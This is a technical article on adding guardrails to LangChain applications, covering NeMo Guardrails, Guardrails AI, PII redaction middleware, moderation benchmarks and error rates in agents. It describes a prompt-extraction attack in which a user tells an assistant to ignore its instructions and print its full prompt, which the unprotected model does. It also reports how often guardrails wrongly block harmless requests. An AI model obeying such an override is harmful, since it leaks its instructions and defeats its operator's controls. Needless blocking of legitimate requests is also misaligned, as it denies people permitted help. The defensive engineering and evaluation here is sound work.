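NVIDIA's *Add Guardrails to a LangChain Chain* uses the example of an assistant that writes technical documentation. A user tells it to ignore its instructions and print "LOL" followed by its full prompt, and the unprotected model does so. NVIDIA then adds a "self check input" rail, which sends the user's message and a written policy to a language model and asks whether to block the message. With this rail, the chain replies, "I'm sorry, I can't respond to that."

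Developers shouldn't copy the ten-rule sample policy without changes. One rule forbids messages that contain code, which people often need to send to a technical writer. Another forbids sharing personal information, so a shop's assistant could refuse a customer who gives an email address to find an order.

When a rail blocks a request to a chain, NVIDIA's `RunnableRails` returns a dictionary that contains only the refusal, so an application that expects other entries, such as a list of sources, has to handle their absence. By default (`passthrough=True`), `RunnableRails` passes the developer's prompt to the model unchanged. Dialog rails need to alter the prompt, which requires `passthrough=False`, but tool calling works properly only with `passthrough=True`.

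The second connection works in the opposite direction, with NeMo Guardrails managing the conversation and calling LangChain for one step of it, such as looking up an order. A developer registers a LangChain chain as an action, and a NeMo flow runs it with a line such as `$result = execute sample_action`. This suits applications whose conversation rules are already in NeMo.

### A blocked request in the agent loop

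The third connection, `GuardrailsMiddleware`, checks before and after every model call in an agent. With the default settings in NVIDIA's *Agent Middleware* and a self-check rail, the question "How can I make a bomb?" would take this path:

1. The agent receives the question, and the middleware runs the input rail before the first model call.
2. The rail asks its checking model whether the message breaks the policy, and the checking model answers "Yes".
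3. The middleware adds the reply "I cannot process this request due to content policy."
4. It jumps to the end of the run, so the agent's main model never receives the question and no tool runs.

If a request passes the input rail but the output rail blocks the model's response, the middleware replaces that response with a similar message. The replacement has no tool calls, so the loop ends there as well. With `raise_on_violation=True`, the middleware raises an exception that names the rail.

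NVIDIA documents several limits of the middleware, two of which affect personal data. The rails check the text of a message but not the arguments of its tool calls, so an agent could call `send_email` with a social security number in the body and the output rail wouldn't inspect it. The middleware also ignores changes that rails make to text. If a rail masks a phone number, the agent still uses the original. NVIDIA chose this to avoid inconsistencies in the agent's state, but a developer who moves a working masking rail from NeMo to the middleware loses its protection without getting an error.

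Output rails can also stop an agent that has done nothing wrong, because a model that calls a tool often returns no text, and the self-check model may classify the empty message as a violation. NVIDIA's workaround is to turn off the output rails, but this also leaves the final answer unchecked. A developer could instead put an output check in LangChain's "after agent" hook, which runs once, on the finished answer.

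The middleware doesn't support streaming, whereas `RunnableRails` does.

NVIDIA still develops NeMo Guardrails, but installing the library no longer installs LangChain, according to the *Release Notes* for version 0.22.0. The library has its own client for models with an OpenAI-compatible interface. For Anthropic, Cohere and other providers with different interfaces, NVIDIA's *Migrating to 0.22* tells developers to install LangChain separately and set `NEMOGUARDRAILS_LLM_FRAMEWORK=langchain`. Without that setting, loading a configuration for one of these providers fails with an error, which prevents the application from starting without its rails.

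Version 0.24.0 also fixed a more dangerous failure, in which the library's newer engine for input and output rails could treat a content-safety response it failed to parse as a passed check. According to NVIDIA's *Release Notes*, the engine now surfaces the error.

### Guardrails AI

The Guardrails AI library, made by a company of the same name, is more modular. A validator is one test, such as whether a text mentions a competitor, and a guard combines one or more validators. Developers can also apply validators to individual fields of structured output, for instance to check that a date is valid.

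Each validator's `on_fail` setting determines what happens when the test fails. The guard can raise an error (`exception`), correct the text (`fix`), remove the failing content (`filter`), or re-ask by sending the model another request for a better answer.

Guardrails AI first connected to LangChain through `GuardrailsOutputParser`, which processes a model's answer after the call. The developer describes the expected output and its checks in a RAIL file, an early Guardrails AI format unrelated to NeMo's rails. In LangChain's code, the parser allows one re-ask by default but has no default model connection, so a developer who wants a second attempt has to supply one. The example in LangChain's template checks for profanity.

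In July 2024, Guardrails AI (2024) announced a simpler way to use guards in LangChain. The method `guard.to_runnable()` turns a guard into a LangChain component, so a developer can write `prompt | model | guard.to_runnable()`. In the announcement's example, a company forbids mentions of Toyota, Honda and Mazda and asks GPT-4 which car is the most reliable. Without the guard, GPT-4 names the Toyota Prius. With the guard set to `fix`, the user learns only that reliability varies by year and depends on the criteria.

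The example in Guardrails AI's *LangChain* guide shows the side effects more clearly. The user asks for the top five airlines for domestic travel in the United States, and the guard removes Delta, American and United. The answer is a list of two airlines, numbered 1 and 3. The guard works as configured, but the user gets an incomplete ranking with no explanation. Re-asking the model could produce a coherent answer but would require another call. For business rules like this, `exception` is often better during testing because it shows the developer how frequently the model breaks the rule.

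The old parser is no longer a good basis for new work. It belongs to `langchain-community`, a package of outside integrations. VaibhavBhinge reported on LangChain's forum, in *Recommended migration path for tools and integrations following the langchain-community sunset?*, that LangChain had ended the package and archived its repository. The runnable wrapper comes from Guardrails AI's own package, so the closure doesn't remove it, and the company still documents it.

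### Choosing between the tools

| Component | What it checks | When | What happens on a match or failure | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `PresidioReversibleAnonymizer` | text that the application passes to it | wherever the developer calls it | inserts fake values and can restore the real ones | archived |
| `PIIMiddleware` | user messages; optionally answers and tool results | before and after model calls | redacts, masks, hashes or raises an exception | current |
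| `piiRedactionMiddleware` (JavaScript) | messages and tool-call arguments sent to the model | around each model call | inserts markers, then restores the real values | deprecated |
| `RunnableRails` | input and output of a model or chain | before and after that step | returns a fixed refusal | current |
| `GuardrailsMiddleware` | message text, but not tool-call arguments | before and after every model call | ends the run or raises an exception | current |
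| `GuardrailsOutputParser` | a model's answer | after the model call | follows the RAIL file; can re-ask | archived |
| `guard.to_runnable()` | the previous step's output | at its place in the chain | fixes, filters or raises an exception | still documented |

An agent can use `PIIMiddleware` and `GuardrailsMiddleware` together, but their order matters. A self-check rail sends the user's message to a language model, and OpenAI's moderation middleware sends it to OpenAI. If either check runs before `PIIMiddleware`, the message leaves the application with the personal data still in it. Developers should therefore put `PIIMiddleware` first in the list.

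## How much developers used these components and how well they worked

There appears to be no published count of the applications that use `OpenAIModerationChain`, `ConstitutionalChain` or the newer middleware. LangChain and LangGraph together are downloaded 90 million times a month, but that total doesn't show how many developers use these components. Before version 1.0, both chains came inside the main LangChain package, so a developer who wanted only a prompt template downloaded them too. Download totals also include automated installs, so one company's test server can add 50 downloads a day by reinstalling LangChain 50 times. Stars on GitHub, the site that hosts LangChain's code, go to the whole project, and tutorials about a component don't show how many developers used it.

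### Evidence of use

Searching public code for a class name would be more direct, but the results would include copies of LangChain itself, course exercises and abandoned experiments, and would leave out companies' private code. Bug reports can be better evidence. The contributor whose moderation chain crashed when their team upgraded LangChain was evidently using the chain, but this shows use by only one team.

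Telemetry, the data that running software reports automatically, covers private applications too. According to Datadog's *State of AI Engineering*, the share of organisations using an agent framework rose from just over 9% in early 2025 to almost 18% a year later. Datadog, which sells monitoring software, measured this from the packages its customers' services depend on. The total covers 35 frameworks, including LangChain, and package dependencies don't show which classes a program uses. The same method could count NeMo Guardrails and Guardrails AI, which developers install separately, but Datadog's list includes neither.

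LangChain's *State of Agent Engineering* reports on a public survey that 1,340 people answered between November 18 and December 2, 2025. About 89% had observability tools, which record what an agent does, 52.4% ran offline evaluations, which test an agent on a fixed set of examples, and 37.3% evaluated agents in live use. The published report gives no adoption rate for guardrails, and the observability figure can't be used as an estimate of it, because recording a bad answer doesn't stop it from reaching the user.

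The previous year's survey, LangChain's *State of AI Agents* (2024), did cover the controls companies had in place. It reports that most companies used guardrails, but its text gives no percentage. Among respondents in technology companies, 51% used two or more control methods, compared with 39% elsewhere. Those methods include tracing, so the figures don't measure guardrail use alone. A "guardrail" could also be a few lines of a company's own code.

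Newer surveys by other companies also don't directly measure how much developers used these components or how well they worked. In Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash*, based on 1,100 responses from April 2026, LangChain's share among agent frameworks is 22% in the text and 26% in a chart. Sixty percent of respondents blocked agents from making unapproved system changes, but that restricts permissions rather than checking content. For *AI Agents in Production 2025* (2025), Cleanlab, which sells tools for making AI more reliable, surveyed 95 people whose companies had agents in production. Fewer than one in three teams were satisfied with their observability and guardrail tools, which suggests the tools had room to improve but gives little indication of how many teams used them.

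*A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps* (Dai, Openja and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study of actual code, covering 157 open-source agent projects with at least 100 GitHub stars each. Credentials could leak through configuration in 155 of them, and 99 of those had some form of secret management or redaction, which mainly protects passwords and API keys, not customers' addresses. Only 8 projects (5.1%) had tests for prompt injection or similar attacks. The study recorded whether safeguards were present, not whether they worked, and it didn't count moderation services or guardrail libraries. Nearly half of the projects were coding tools, which have less need to screen for abuse than a shop's AI assistant does.

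### The Enkrypt AI comparison

*No Free Lunch With Guardrails* (Kuamr, Birur and colleagues, April 2025) tested OpenAI's moderation endpoint, Guardrails AI and NeMo Guardrails, among other products. The researchers work for Enkrypt AI, which sells a competing product and included it in the test. Some of the datasets contain attacks, such as attempts to persuade a model to ignore its safety rules. Others contain harmless prompts, including some that resemble attacks or touch on sensitive subjects.

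They scored each service with a weighted F1 score. F1 combines two measures. Precision is the share of flagged prompts that really are harmful, and recall is the share of harmful prompts that the check flags:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a dataset contains 100 harmful prompts, and a check flags 80 prompts, of which 60 are harmful. Precision is 0.75, recall is 0.60, and F1 is about 0.67. Weighted F1 is the average of the separate F1 scores for harmful and harmless prompts, weighted by how many of each the dataset contains. A perfect score is 1.

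| Dataset | OpenAI moderation | Guardrails AI | NeMo Guardrails with GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildJailbreak (attacks) | 0.608 | 0.619 | 0.917 |
| SAGE (attacks) | 0.835 | 0.600 | 0.978 |
| XTRAM (prompt injection) | 0.702 | 0.819 | 0.937 |
| Harmless prompts that resemble jailbreaks | 0.863 | 0.620 | 0.640 |
| PHTest (harmless, sensitive subjects) | 0.896 | 0.917 | 0.928 |
| Arena (ordinary requests) | 0.995 | 0.920 | 0.858 |
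| Average delay, harmless sets | 0.26 s | 0.36 s | 1.02 s |
| Average delay, attack sets | 0.28 s | 0.35 s | 0.69 s |

NeMo Guardrails did best on the attacks, but its scores on harmless prompts are worse than they look. If every prompt in a set is harmless, and Kuamr and colleagues calculated the score in the standard way, precision for the harmless class is always 1. The score then depends only on *s*, the share of prompts that the check lets through:

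F1 = 2*s* / (1 + *s*)

On this reading, NeMo Guardrails' score of 0.640 on the jailbreak-like prompts means that it wrongly blocked 53% of them, compared with 55% for Guardrails AI and 24% for the moderation endpoint. NeMo Guardrails' higher score of 0.858 on the ordinary Arena requests would still mean that it blocked one in four, compared with about one in a hundred for the moderation endpoint.

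The endpoint did poorly on WildJailbreak partly because its categories don't cover attempts to manipulate a model. NeMo Guardrails' results depend heavily on the model that does the checking, and a newer model than GPT-4o mini would probably make fewer mistakes of both kinds. Guardrails AI's results depend on the choice of validators. A guard that only looks for competitors' names, like the one in the Toyota example, would let through every attack in the test.

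These results call for some caution because Enkrypt AI had a stake in them. Several of the people involved had also created the SAGE dataset, and they built two more attack sets for this comparison. Enkrypt AI's service scored a perfect 1.000 on one of those two sets. The WildJailbreak result is more credible because others created that dataset and NeMo Guardrails outscored Enkrypt AI's service on it, 0.917 to 0.843.

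None of these figures measures LangChain's code. Kuamr and colleagues gave each service a text and recorded whether the service passed or rejected it. LangChain's moderation middleware should get the same result from OpenAI for the same text. But a wrapper can't catch what the detector misses, and it can miss more if, for instance, it never sends the detector the tool results. It can also add errors, as when NeMo's output rail blocks an agent because a tool call came with no text. A team therefore has to test its whole application to know how well it works.

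### The current moderation model

OpenAI's current moderation model dates from September 2024, as do the accuracy figures that OpenAI republished in June 2026. The figures are AUPRC scores, which measure the area under a curve of precision against recall across all thresholds, with 1 being perfect. Scores were lowest for threatening harassment (0.637) and self-harm instructions (0.673), and highest for sexual content (0.950). But LangChain's components act on OpenAI's overall flag, and AUPRC doesn't show how often that flag is wrong.

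At the model's launch, OpenAI reported a 42% improvement over its predecessor on an internal test in 40 languages, so older audits may no longer apply. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) used five million queries to test five commercial moderation services, apparently including OpenAI's older model. All five missed hate speech that avoided slurs and obvious keywords. They also wrongly flagged people arguing against hate speech or reclaiming slurs. OpenAI's and Amazon's services did slightly better than the rest.

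*POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared 19 guardrails on more than 100,000 examples based on real safety policies. With the newer model, the endpoint caught 46.9% of the violations in cybersecurity, 14.7% in social media messaging, 9.1% in finance and 0.1% in code generation. These figures are low mostly because the policies cover things like insider trading and insecure code, which OpenAI's thirteen categories leave out. But messaging is closer to the endpoint's purpose, and another guardrail, WildGuard, caught 85.1% of the violations there. The paper also found that every guardrail remained vulnerable to attacks optimised against it.

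The categories a moderation model covers also affect how many false positives it produces. Therapists and clients often discuss distressing subjects, and *AI Content Moderation in Therapy Conversations* (2026) reports that OpenAI's model flagged 2% of the annotated material, while Meta's Llama Guard 3 flagged 28%. About 90% of Llama Guard's flags came from a category for specialised advice, such as medical advice, that OpenAI's model doesn't have. A team choosing between the two should therefore compare their categories before their scores.

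### Checks that read retrieved documents

Many LangChain applications search a collection of documents and add the results to the prompt. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested whether harmless documents can change a guardrail's verdict. Five guardrail models judged each of 6,795 harmful requests twice, once alone and once with five passages from Wikipedia.

When the guardrail models judged requests, their verdicts changed in 10.9% of cases on average. Of those changes, 72% were from right to wrong, so the guardrail accepted a harmful request it had previously caught. When the models judged answers, 8.4% of verdicts changed. Adding a single passage was enough to cause much of this effect. More reasoning effort and a prompt that explained the context helped only a little.

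She and her colleagues tested three versions of Llama Guard and two of OpenAI's open-weight models, not LangChain's components. But NeMo's self-check rail also uses a language model to judge the text, so it may well have the same weakness. If it does, the position of the rail matters. With `guardrails | chain`, the rail can check the user's message before the chain adds any documents. With `prompt | (guardrails | model)`, it checks the finished prompt, including the documents. Checking the message first and the documents separately avoids mixing them, but requires an extra check.

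### Missed personal data

`PIIMiddleware` finds its built-in types of data mainly by matching patterns. *Redacting Personal Data* (2026) compared this approach with Presidio on 100 documents containing 900 personal details. Pattern matching caught 800 and missed the other 100, all names of references, which were not available to the program in advance. Presidio caught all 900 but was slower, with a median time of 38 milliseconds against 0.2. Few users would notice the difference next to a model call that takes seconds.

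LangChain's defaults would do much worse on those documents than the patterns in the test. The 900 details were of nine kinds, and `PIIMiddleware` covers only one of them, email addresses, without a custom detector. The defaults could therefore redact at most 100 of the 900.

Presidio's perfect score doesn't carry over to harder material. In *REDACT* (2026), it found only 7% of the most sensitive details, compared with 74% for GPT-4.1 and 77% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. It found 2% of details that the text gave only in part. In *PIIBench* (2026), Presidio had the best F1 of the systems tested, at just 0.1385, and found none of 23 card numbers. *PIIBench* counts a detection only if both the type and the exact boundaries are right. A redactor that hides a phone number under the wrong label still protects it, so the score understates the practical benefit. Missing every card number is a more serious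 failure, unless the numbers were invented and fail the checksum.

Presidio can also redact too much. *SurrogateShield* (2026), which promotes a rival tool, reports that Presidio's precision on birth dates is 50.78%, because it flags dates of every kind. In the shop example, this could remove a delivery date that the assistant needs.

A large language model can't completely replace Presidio. In *Mind the Gap* (2026), one model missed 22.3% of names in unfamiliar text, while Presidio found every social security number and IP address. Combining detectors makes sense when their weaknesses differ. But a language model used for detection has to run on the company's own computers, or at least with a provider the company trusts with the data.

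### How errors accumulate in an agent

A chatbot that checks one message and one reply has two chances to make a mistake. An agent that calls its model ten times, with a check before and after each call, has 20. If each check wrongly stops harmless text with probability *p*, and the errors are independent, the chance that *n* checks stop a harmless run is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

With a false-positive rate of *p* = 1% per check and *n* = 20 checks per run, about 18% of harmless runs would fail (1 − 0.99^20), some of them after the agent had done most of its work. To keep failures to 1% of harmless runs, each check would need a false-positive rate of about 0.05%.

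In practice, errors aren't fully independent. A check that reads the same user message before every model call usually gives the same result each time, as *AI Content Moderation in Therapy Conversations* found when it ran each model five times on every conversation. Rechecking old text therefore adds few false positives, though it still adds delay. Checking new tool results and replies does increase the risk of false positives. At the speeds Kuamr and colleagues measured on harmless prompts, 20 checks in sequence would take about 5 seconds with the moderation endpoint and 20 seconds with NeMo Guardrails.

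The case for several checks is that one may catch what another misses. Suppose each of two independent checks catches 70% of harmful messages and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones:

| Rule | Harmful messages caught | Harmless messages blocked |
|---|---|---|
| one check | 70% | 1% |
| two checks, block if either flags | 91% | 1.99% |
| two checks, block only if both flag | 49% | 0.01% |

The value of blocking a message when either of two checks flags it depends on how common harmful messages are. If 100 in 100,000 are harmful, the second check catches 21 more of them but also blocks about 990 more harmless messages. That may be worthwhile when a missed message could lead to serious harm, but not when it would only be rude. The second check also catches fewer additional harmful messages if both checks rely on similar language models, which are likely to miss the same things. A pattern for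 card numbers and a model that recognises names complement each other better than two general safety prompts do.

Developers can also check each piece of text only once, when it first appears. An agent that makes ten model calls has at least nine rounds of tool use between them. Checking the user's message, each round's results and the final answer takes 11 checks, which lowers the chance of wrongly stopping a harmless run from 18% to about 10%. This leaves the agent's tool calls unchecked, so consequential ones, such as issuing a refund, need a separate control. Human approval is an obvious option, and Dai and colleagues found approval or authorisation controls in at least 143 of their 157 projects.
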